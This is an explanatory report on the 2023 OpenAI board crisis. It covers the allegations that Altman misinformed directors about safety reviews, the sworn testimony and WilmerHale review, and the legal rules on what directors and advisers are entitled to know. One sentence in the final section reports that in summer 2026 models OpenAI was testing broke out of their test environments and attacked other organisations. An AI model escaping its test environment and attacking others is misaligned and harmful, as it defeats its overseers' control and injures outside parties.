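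## What OpenAI's directors say they were told wrongly

Former OpenAI directors accuse Altman of giving them inaccurate information, as well as withholding information, about safety reviews and about what directors had said about one another. A director who has been told nothing about a subject may still ask about it, but has no reason to ask after getting a wrong answer.

A misstatement also does more damage than an omission when it comes to light. After the outside directors read about ChatGPT on Twitter, they could still believe what Altman had told them on other subjects. Once they thought he had told them something untrue, they had reason to doubt his earlier assurances too, and part-time directors can recheck only a few of those. Toner said in 2024 that a board cannot work if it distrusts the chief executive, its "main conduit" to the company, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI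 Board Members*.

Several witnesses called Altman's statements lies, but the evidence that he said inaccurate things is considerably stronger than the evidence about what he intended.

### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft review body, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Keach Hagey's reporting. Toner found this out by asking for the documentation, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which also summarises Hagey's account.

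If Altman had not mentioned approvals, a director who worked on AI policy would probably have asked whether anyone had reviewed the features. His assurance answered that question in advance, and the answer was apparently wrong for two of the three features. It also made the review process appear to be keeping up with the company's plans, when one approval out of three suggests that products were getting ahead of it. Toner said in 2024 that inaccurate information about safety processes had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well they were working, Silicon UK reported.

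Altman may have confused an internal sign-off with the joint body's approval by mistake, or assumed that two unfinished reviews were complete. A deliberate lie would have been risky, since anyone could have checked it against the records, but an executive who had rarely seen a part-time director ask for records might not have worried much. The approval records are not public, so the claim rests on Hagey's reporting, which draws on insiders, and probably on Toner's recollection.

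### What the lawyers thought about GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department thought the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing".

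Murati was an executive, so a wrong statement to her did not itself misinform an overseer. But it could have led her to release the model without review, defeating the directors' safeguard without their knowledge. Toner testified in her own video deposition that Altman had also told the board that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported her testimony, and its account of what Altman told the board does not mention lawyers.

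Whether the model needed a review is a separate question from whether the lawyers had said it didn't. thezvi, who is harshly critical of Altman, thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" but misreporting the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable. The review body's triggers depended on a model's capabilities, so a cheaper version of an approved model might not have crossed a new threshold. If Altman had said that he himself thought no review was needed, Murati could have argued with him. By attributing that view to the legal department, he made it sound like a settled question that an engineer had little standing to dispute.

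The witnesses also disagree about what happened next. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the review. According to AI Directory, Murati said she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Both could be right if the review came after the first release. Murati was much closer to the work, so her account is probably more reliable on this point. But if she is right, a director of the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI testified years later that a safety review had not happened when it had, and nobody had corrected her.

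### What directors supposedly said about each other

In October 2023 Toner and others published a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", ways for users to get around a model's safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her. She testified that the paper worried him because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company.

Like Altman, Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, disliked the paper. He remembered it as praising Anthropic, a competitor, and said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that publishing it had been "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony.

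According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board over the paper, but McCauley had not said this. Toner had already alleged on a podcast that Altman lied to other directors to push her out, Hetzner reported. McCauley later testified that Altman had misrepresented her position to another director, according to TechCrunch.

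Proving that Altman misstated McCauley's words to Sutskever would require establishing both what she said and what Altman told Sutskever she had said. McCauley knows what she said, but only Altman and Sutskever heard their conversation. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point", but he did not remember the specifics. McCauley may also have made a milder remark that Altman exaggerated or misheard. Her testimony makes a misstatement likely but does not show exactly what he said.

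The alleged remark could have changed the balance of the board. If Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner to go, he could count McCauley, Altman, Brockman and himself, four of the six directors, in favor of removing her. McCauley could have corrected him if he had called her. But Sutskever said he had not interacted with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, so Altman could tell the directors what their colleagues thought as well as what the company was doing.

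### Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023, people who worked for Altman began talking to the outside directors about him. Toner later said that two executives had accused him of "psychological abuse" and provided evidence of lying and manipulation. She did not name them in that account, but the description fits Sutskever and Murati.

Murati's complaints were mainly about management. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, Brockman reported to her but went straight to Altman when they disagreed. After she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she promised not to share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, he was cutting off one of the few ways directors could learn about the company without him.

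Sutskever talked about Altman's management to Toner, and then to the other two outside directors, D'Angelo and McCauley. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the directors a separate memo criticising Brockman.

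Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from his live testimony that he also spent about a year collecting evidence. In the deposition, he said "planning" was the wrong word for that period, because removal was not feasible until departures left a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

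He was a director throughout that year, with the same duty as the others to oversee the chief executive, but he kept a serious concern to himself while he thought the board would side with Altman. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a friendly board more, whereas this senior executive told OpenAI's board more after it had become less friendly to his boss. A board that wants to hear from people below the chief executive may therefore have to convince them that it is willing to act.

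The new information freed the directors from relying on Altman but made them rely on Murati. Sutskever testified that "most or all" of his screenshots came from her. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy took him through the memo and asked how he knew what he had written:

- The section on GPT-4 Turbo, which he titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon.
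- His claim about why Altman had left the start-up investor Y Combinator came from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He had not asked Lightcap.
- He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended the meetings at which, he wrote, Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback.
- He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain employees, including Bob McGrew. He did not know whether they had.

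When Eddy asked why he had not checked with the people he named, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati.

Suppose a director thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that a witness is three times as likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. After hearing one witness, the director should think it 75% likely to be true. A second witness with separate knowledge would raise that to 90%, but one who was only repeating the first would leave it at 75%. The outside directors may have thought they had two executives' word for what had happened with GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever was repeating Murati's account.

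The screenshots were better evidence than hearsay because they showed what Altman and Brockman had texted each other, regardless of who shared them. But Murati chose which messages to share. The directors had the same problem with Altman's reports, because he chose what to include in them.

Sutskever did know some things directly. He testified that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". According to thezvi's summary, Altman had promised each of them control over the direction of research. Sutskever considered this lying. TechCrunch described the executives' complaints as being about a conflict-averse style. A manager who hates disappointing people might say the same things without planning to deceive anyone, though Sutskever and Pachocki would have been equally misinformed.

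By 2025 Sutskever realised that he had not known first-hand whether Altman supported or opposed a review of GPT-4 Turbo, although he had thought he knew at the time. He described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He also said he had learned no facts since then that had changed his view. He regretted how he had checked the accusations but did not withdraw them. He still held a financial stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, so he had no obvious financial reason to damage Altman.

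The outside directors had some evidence of their own. Toner had reportedly discovered the missing approvals from documents, McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, and D'Angelo had learned by chance that Altman owned the Startup Fund. The memo fitted a suspicion they already had, which made it more believable and may also have made them less inclined to check it.

### "Not consistently candid"

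On 17 November 2023, the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

The announcement contained no examples, so this time the directors were withholding important information from the company's staff and investors. thezvi attributes this largely to their wish to protect Murati by not revealing how much of their evidence came from her. According to his summary, they did not explain the dismissal even to Murati when they asked her to become interim chief executive.

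The directors' case therefore depended on Murati, who could not openly support it and was still in contact with Altman. In a text exchange that week, later a trial exhibit, Altman asked her whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she told him they were very bad, according to Fortune (2026). Murati then turned against the board, which thezvi attributes to how badly the board had communicated.

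Most of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. By then the argument was about whether OpenAI would survive, and little of it concerned what Altman had told the board. Altman returned the following Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

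The employees' support for Altman is weak evidence that he had been candid, because they had not seen the memo and some wanted him back for other reasons. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified about the India test, signed the letter calling for his return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

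Secrecy made the accusations harder to check and to explain. If the directors had called Kwon, Yoon and McGrew, Altman might have heard about it within hours. Toner has said that the directors felt they had to take Altman by surprise, and Sutskever also feared that he would find out. But they could have removed Altman from the office first, perhaps by suspending him, and then questioned him and the people in the memo. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

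### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board as part of the agreement on Altman's return. They formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the report itself.

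WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal, and that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. This clears the directors of inventing a pretext, but it does not establish that Altman had misinformed them, because they could have accurately reported a mistaken belief. The summary does not address any of the individual statements the directors complained about.

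According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This seems to conflict with how much Toner and McCauley have said about safety reviews, but a director could be alarmed that Altman had misreported a review of GPT-4 without thinking GPT-4 itself was dangerous. The distinction is narrow, though, because reports about safety reviews were one of the few ways these directors could find out whether a product was safe.

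WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's deposition supports this criticism. Altman's response would have mattered most for the three GPT-4 features, because the directors could have asked him to produce the missing approvals.

The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Boards are rarely obliged to dismiss anyone, so the finding doesn't settle whether a reasonable board would have dismissed him. After the review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman back his board seat and adopted several governance changes. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier, was a member of the new board.

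Taylor told reporters that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust", but the important question is whether Altman gave the directors a reason to stop trusting him. WilmerHale had access to documents that might have answered it, presumably including the records of the Deployment Safety Board. The public has only the company's short account of what the lawyers found, so it relies on a summary, much as the directors had.

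Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge.

Taylor and Summers defended Altman again in The Economist in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had argued in the magazine that AI companies could not govern themselves. They rejected the former directors' account, cited the WilmerHale review and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming over six months of almost daily contact with the company. They were well placed to judge those six months, but their experience is weak evidence of what he told a different board in 2022 and 2023. When they began working with him, he had just lost his job for a few days over doubts about his candour, and he had every reason to be careful with the people investigating him.

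### Sworn evidence in *Musk v. Altman*

Most of the people involved testified under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified by video that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She described a pattern of behaviour and said the dismissal had no single cause, according to Fortune. McCauley, also by video, told the jury that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said she had heard that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy the dishonesty, Piedmont Exedra reported.

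Murati's evidence was narrower. She complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But she called her criticism "completely management related", TechYes (2026) reported. She wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Her evidence supports the directors' facts more than their view that nobody could oversee Altman, since she seems to have seen the problem as a badly run executive team.

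She and Sutskever have both since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about their evidence. That reason applies less to Sutskever's memo, because he wrote it while he still worked at OpenAI.

Altman testified on 12 May. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, he said "I believe so". Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost any honest witness would have to admit that. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Molo confronting him with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said about him, but general questions about honesty were unlikely to settle what the safety board had approved or what Kwon had said.

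Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told people that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. This is a sensible standard for a nonprofit whose mission includes safety, but Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did either thing. Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that Altman released the model without a safety review.

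On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They answered only verdict-form questions about the time limit, The Decoder (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not have to decide whom to believe about Altman's candour. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal would probably deal with the time limit first, so a higher court may never consider Altman's candour either.

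### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The outside directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them | WilmerHale's finding; Toner and McCauley under oath | Documented |
| Sutskever sent them a memo accusing Altman of lying, based largely on Murati's screenshots | The memo, a court exhibit; Sutskever under oath | Documented, though this does not prove the accusations |
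| Altman told different executives conflicting things | Murati and Sutskever, each from experience | Testified to by more than one person |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, who checked with Kwon; McCauley and Sutskever repeat the claim | Testified to by more than one person, but only Murati at first hand |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the joint review | Toner says yes; Murati says she made sure of a review | Disputed |
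| Altman told the board that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review | Toner under oath | One account |
| Altman told the board that three GPT-4 features had approval when only one did | Hagey's reporting | One account; the records would settle it |
| Altman misreported McCauley's view of Toner | McCauley under oath; Sutskever does not recall the details | One direct account, of half the exchange |

The evidence that Altman made inaccurate statements is strongest for what he told other executives. It is weaker for what he told the directors, although their public charge against him was about what he told them. This is partly because the directors heard many of his statements in conversation, which leaves no record unless somebody takes minutes.

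"Not consistently candid" is a weaker charge than "lied", and it covers omissions as well as false statements. The charge holds up reasonably well if it includes Altman's failure to tell the board about his ownership of the Startup Fund and the ChatGPT launch, even if he made each inaccurate statement in good faith. The more serious accusation, that he deliberately deceived the board about safety reviews, remains unproven. The Deployment Safety Board's records from late 2022 to November 2023 would show what it had approved and when, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have released them.

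## What the law entitles directors to know

In 2023 every director of OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal right to inspect its records, and Altman had a legal duty to tell the board what it needed to know. No director appears to have gone to court over either. Both rules come mainly from the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate and where OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit in 2015.

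### A director's right to the records

Under section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a director may examine the company's records for a purpose related to the director's job. This would include checking whether a safety body had approved a product, but not collecting customer lists for a rival business. Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*, describes a director's access as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of the other directors. A chief executive therefore cannot share papers with allies on the board and withhold them from critics.

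A shareholder who wants company records has to show a proper purpose, but when a director asks, the company has to show that the purpose is improper. Directors can lose this advantage by behaving badly in court. In one case before the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, a director withheld documents and refused to answer questions about a state investigation into Medicaid fraud at the company. The court's report recommended that he should have to prove his purpose. It found that he had done so, despite having other motives, and recommended giving him certain materials that other directors received.

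Under the rules in force until 2025, a company had five business days to respond to a director's demand, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). After that, the director could sue in the Court of Chancery. Such cases move quickly for litigation but can still take months, so a director who hears on Monday that a launch is due on Friday will not get the test results in time this way.

Each director holds the right individually, so it is most useful to a minority, because a majority can order the staff to produce a document. The four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 were a majority of the six-member board and could have given that order. Before Sutskever joined them, the three outside directors could not outvote the three insiders, and section 220(d) was probably their strongest formal tool.

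Directors who leave a board generally lose the right to inspect its records. A California appeals court applied this rule to a bank director in Fowler v. Golden Pacific Bancorp (reproduced by FindHOALaw). When Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left OpenAI's board, they therefore lost access to the records that could have confirmed or disproved their account of Altman.

### California's stronger rule

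California gives directors of its own nonprofits broader access to records. Section 6334 of the state's Corporations Code, quoted in full in Nonprofit Law Blog's *California*, gives every director "the absolute right at any reasonable time" to inspect and copy records of every kind. The director does not have to give a reason. If a nonprofit refuses, a superior court can enforce the right. Counsel Stack's *California § 6334* (1978) shows that the section dates from 1978 and was still in force in 2026.

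The "absolute" right to inspect records has turned out to have limits. In 1994 Mary and Stephen Havlicek, who held two of the five board seats at Coast-to-Coast Analytical Services, opposed a merger and asked for the company's records. The company withheld some because it suspected them of planning a competing business. The Havliceks sued five days before the planned closing date, and the trial court turned them down the next day. The merger had closed by the time Yegan (1995), in *Havlicek v. Coast-to-Coast Analytic Services, Inc*, applied section 1602, the equivalent rule for business corporations. He decided that the Havliceks should get an inspection, but that a court could attach conditions if the company produced evidence that they would otherwise misuse what they found.

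Delaware's section 220(d) governed the inspection rights of OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco, but its nonprofit was a Delaware one, and California's section 6334 covers California nonprofits. Delaware nonprofits are usually nonstock corporations, which have no shareholders. According to JD Supra, members of their governing bodies have the same inspection right as other directors. OpenAI's bylaws could have expanded that right.

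The Havliceks' company was also a Delaware corporation, but section 1602 expressly covers companies incorporated in other states if their main executive office is in California. Section 6334 has no such clause. The argument for California law would be stronger for Anthropic and for the company that now builds OpenAI's models, since both are Delaware business corporations run from San Francisco. Delaware's judges would probably resist it. In JUUL Labs v. Grove (2020), the Court of Chancery held that Delaware law alone governs shareholders' inspection rights in a Delaware company.

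OpenAI's structure also left room for dispute over which records directors could see, because the nonprofit's subsidiaries built the models. Section 1602 mentions subsidiaries' records, but section 6334 and Delaware's provision for directors do not. The nonprofit's directors had a good argument that they were entitled to see records the nonprofit had the power to obtain, but an executive who wanted to delay them could have contested it.

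Delaware rewrote section 220 in March 2025. Delaware Litigation, a law blog, describes this as a change to shareholders' rights. The new text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "books and records" as nine classes of mostly formal documents, such as board minutes, annual accounts and materials that the board received in connection with its decisions. But the definition applies to the whole section, including directors' long-standing right to inspect records. A company might therefore argue that directors, too, can now demand only the listed documents.

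If a court agreed, the right would lose most of its value, because a director could demand little beyond the papers executives had already chosen to give the board. The argument looks weak, since the legislature was trying to limit demands by shareholders. But a company could now use it to delay a director's request, which it could not have done in 2023.

### What executives must report without being asked

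Directors who rely on a right to inspect must find the information themselves, but executives also have duties to volunteer it. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, sets out the general rule for agents, who act for another person or organisation (the principal) and under its control. An agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's work. The duty covers facts the agent ought to know, but doesn't apply if sharing them would breach a higher duty to somebody else.

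A chief executive is the company's agent, and the board normally receives information on the company's behalf. The duty in section 8.11 depends on what the principal wants to know, so a board can make the duty much more precise by telling the chief executive what it wants to hear about. If OpenAI's directors had written to Altman that they wanted to hear about every public launch, he could not have said that ChatGPT seemed too minor to mention.

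John Haley, chief executive of the consultancy Towers Watson, negotiated its merger with another company. In City of Fort Myers v. Haley (2020), shareholders alleged that he had not told his board about a proposal that could greatly increase his pay after the merger. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the directors would plausibly have wanted to know this about the person negotiating for them. The OpenAI Startup Fund raised a similar question, although Altman denied any financial interest in it.

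In re McDonald's (2023) extended officers' duties beyond sharing what they know to include watching for trouble. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the fast-food company's former head of human resources, over its handling of sexual harassment. The judge, J. Travis Laster, ruled in January that officers must gather information about the part of the business they run and report red flags, meaning warning signs serious enough to require action, to their superiors or the board. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while the head of one department would usually have to report only problems in that department, unless a problem elsewhere was glaring.

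Laster still dismissed the shareholders' case a few weeks later, because the directors had responded to the warnings and could decide for themselves whether the company should sue Fairhurst. An officer who fails in this duty is liable only if he acted in bad faith, so an executive who honestly thought the missing review in India was trivial would probably not be liable.

The duty is even harder to enforce at a nonprofit. The claim belongs to the company, and OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to bring it on the company's behalf. In 2023 only the board or a state attorney general could realistically have sued Altman for failing to inform the directors, and a board that has lost confidence in its chief executive will usually dismiss him long before suing him.

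### The board's duty to find out

Directors share responsibility with executives for keeping themselves informed. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen approved a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system that gives them the information they need, including whether the company is obeying the law. Before that, lawyers had often relied on a 1963 decision under which directors had no duty to look for wrongdoing unless something made them suspicious.

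Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both kinds of breach require bad faith, so shareholders' claims seldom succeeded before Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). In that case, Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors argued that Blue Bell followed official food-safety rules and managers briefed them on operations. The court held that this was not enough at a company whose whole business was making ice cream.

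OpenAI's directors had some of this responsibility too. Toner and McCauley complained that executives had not kept the board informed about safety, but in 2022 outsiders held six of the nine seats. If those six had agreed, they could have required regular safety reports over the insiders' objections.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors faced the same kind of claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders used their own inspection rights to obtain board records, then sued. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the claim against the directors go ahead.

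Managers regularly briefed the board on production, costs and deliveries, and safety came up mainly in connection with those subjects. At that stage Zurn had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true, and on those facts no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no standing duty to report on it. Managers had seen warning signs that never reached the directors. After the first crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg took about a week to write to the board. The directors first held a call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

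The directors objected in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* (2021) that Zurn had ruled on a "partial record". The two sides settled that November, so no trial resolved the objection. People familiar with the talks did not expect the directors to admit wrongdoing, according to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*.

Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the suit, lists the changes Boeing accepted. At least three directors had to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer had to report regularly to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee.

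Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for five years to hear employees' safety concerns. The filing called this person a "neutral third party", according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. But the ombudsperson reported to the chief aerospace safety officer, so employees who used this route still depended on an executive to inform the board.

The directors learned much more after the settlement. According to Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a register of known risks, figures on repairs to defective work and updates on the programme through which employees raised concerns. Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably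 practicable.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. Nobody had inspected the finished job or recorded the removal, so directors could not have discovered the missing bolts by using their right to inspect company records. Like the board, executives apparently did not know the bolts were missing. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and planned for some members to join a factory inspection, which took place on 18 January.

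Shareholders sued again, in a complaint that spent 95 pages on reports the directors had received and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The reports described general risks and what managers were doing about them, and she did not want to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, which would have given boards a reason to ask for less information.

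Some of those reports gave the directors very little information. In 2022 and 2023 the directors learned that the US Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders argued that the directors had therefore been warned about missing records of removed parts, the same kind of failure that preceded the accident. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about, which helped the directors in court. A board whose main aim was to prevent accidents would have asked to see the notices.

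Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm represented Boeing and the directors, concluded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (2026) that detailed records and clear channels for reporting problems help boards defend themselves. That gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system, but a weaker reason to make it work well, because a good-faith effort meets the legal duty even when the system misses something important.

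Zurn also distinguished the risk of breaking the law from ordinary business risk, which directors have far more freedom to judge. This makes the duty less useful for AI safety than for aircraft or food safety. In 2023 no American statute required a company to test a language model before releasing it, so a court might well have treated a missed safety review as a business matter. Newer AI laws have begun to require some safety procedures.

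### Why directors seldom demand documents

A director has to know enough about a matter to ask for information on it. Toner reportedly discovered the missing approvals for GPT-4 features by requesting the paperwork, but Altman had already told the board that the features existed.

Delaware law also makes it fairly safe for directors not to investigate. Section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. Part-time directors could hardly do the job without this protection. But a director is protected if she accepts the chief executive's summary, while asking for the underlying files means extra work and may uncover a problem that she then has to deal with. The protection weakens once she has good reason to distrust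 the source, as OpenAI's outside directors believed they had by November 2023.

Reading the files also takes time. The shareholders in the first Boeing case obtained more than 600,000 pages and had law firms to read them. California's Section 1602 lets a director send an agent or a lawyer to inspect the records, which helps only if the director can find and pay one.

Fear of damaging relationships with colleagues may be the biggest deterrent to formal demands and lawsuits. A director who makes a formal demand is telling the chief executive that she doubts his word, and one who sues her own company may find that other directors stop confiding in her. If Adams and Ferreira are right that executives tell a stricter board less, a director who obtains documents this way could lose the informal conversations that told her what to ask for. At OpenAI, a demand would also have warned Altman of the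 investigation that Sutskever wanted to hide from him.

Routine access avoids much of this awkwardness. If every summary comes with the full test report, no director has to single anyone out by asking for it.

### Advisers have only what a contract gives them

Axon's ethics board and DeepMind Health's review panel had none of these statutory rights, because their members were not directors. The executives were legally required to inform their companies, not outside advisers. A board observer is in much the same position. Any right to information that advisers or observers have must come from an agreement with the company or from rules it has bound itself to follow.

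It is uncertain whether Axon's Operating Principles amounted to a contract. Axon called the principles commitments, paid the members and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, so the members could have argued that the promise to consult them was part of a bargain. Axon could have replied that the principles were a statement of policy, which companies can generally change. A judge would also have had to decide how early Axon had to consult the members, since the principles set no deadline.

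A clear contract would still need someone to enforce it. An ethics board usually cannot sue in its own name because it is not a legal person. Individual members could sue if they had signed the contract, but they would have trouble getting a useful remedy. Damages would be tiny, because members lose almost no money when the company fails to consult them. A judge might order the company to consult them before going ahead, but would have discretion to refuse. Axon's advisers would have had about 48 hours to find a lawyer and get such an order.

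The patients or schoolchildren whom an advisory body is meant to protect usually cannot enforce a contract between its members and the company unless the contract gives them that right. In England, where DeepMind Health was based, a 1999 statute lets the parties to a contract give a third party the right to sue. DeepMind Health could have used this statute to let hospitals enforce promises about the panel's access.

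A company can also make its promises to a separate organisation that has the money and lawyers to enforce them. Meta set up a trust and a company to run its Oversight Board, so the board does not depend on individual members to sue over a broken agreement. But Meta funds the trust, and the trustees would have to be willing to sue Meta.

Regulators can sometimes act when advisers cannot. The Federal Trade Commission has pursued many companies for breaking privacy promises to consumers. It might also pursue a company that advertised its ethics board and then bypassed it, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Axon's customers were mainly police departments, which may not have cared much whether the company had consulted its critics.

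## Briefings, documents and observer seats in current AI company rules

Since OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, AI companies have written more rules about what information their overseers should receive. OpenAI has the most detailed published rules, partly because two state attorneys general required some of them before letting the company restructure. The rules were in force in the summer of 2026, when models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations.

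### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it said members would "be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations" for major releases (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also commits the company to giving the committee regular reports on its tests of current and future models and on its monitoring after a release. These commitments outline a standing briefing, but OpenAI set no interval for the reports and did not list what they must contain, so a member would find it hard to show that something was missing.

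An appendix on decision-making in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework states that the committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership as necessary". The word "visibility" doesn't specify who shows the committee what, or when. The power to require reports is a real information right because executives have to answer, but it sets no deadline, and the committee has to know what to ask for.

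The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision, but the appendix does not require him to wait for the committee's view first. He often seems to have waited anyway, since Kolter testified that the committee had repeatedly asked for more data before its final review.

OpenAI makes a clearer promise about some safety information to its employees than to the committee. Any employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. The company also promises to document the reports that the group receives and the reasons for its decisions. The committee could ask specifically for those records before every launch.

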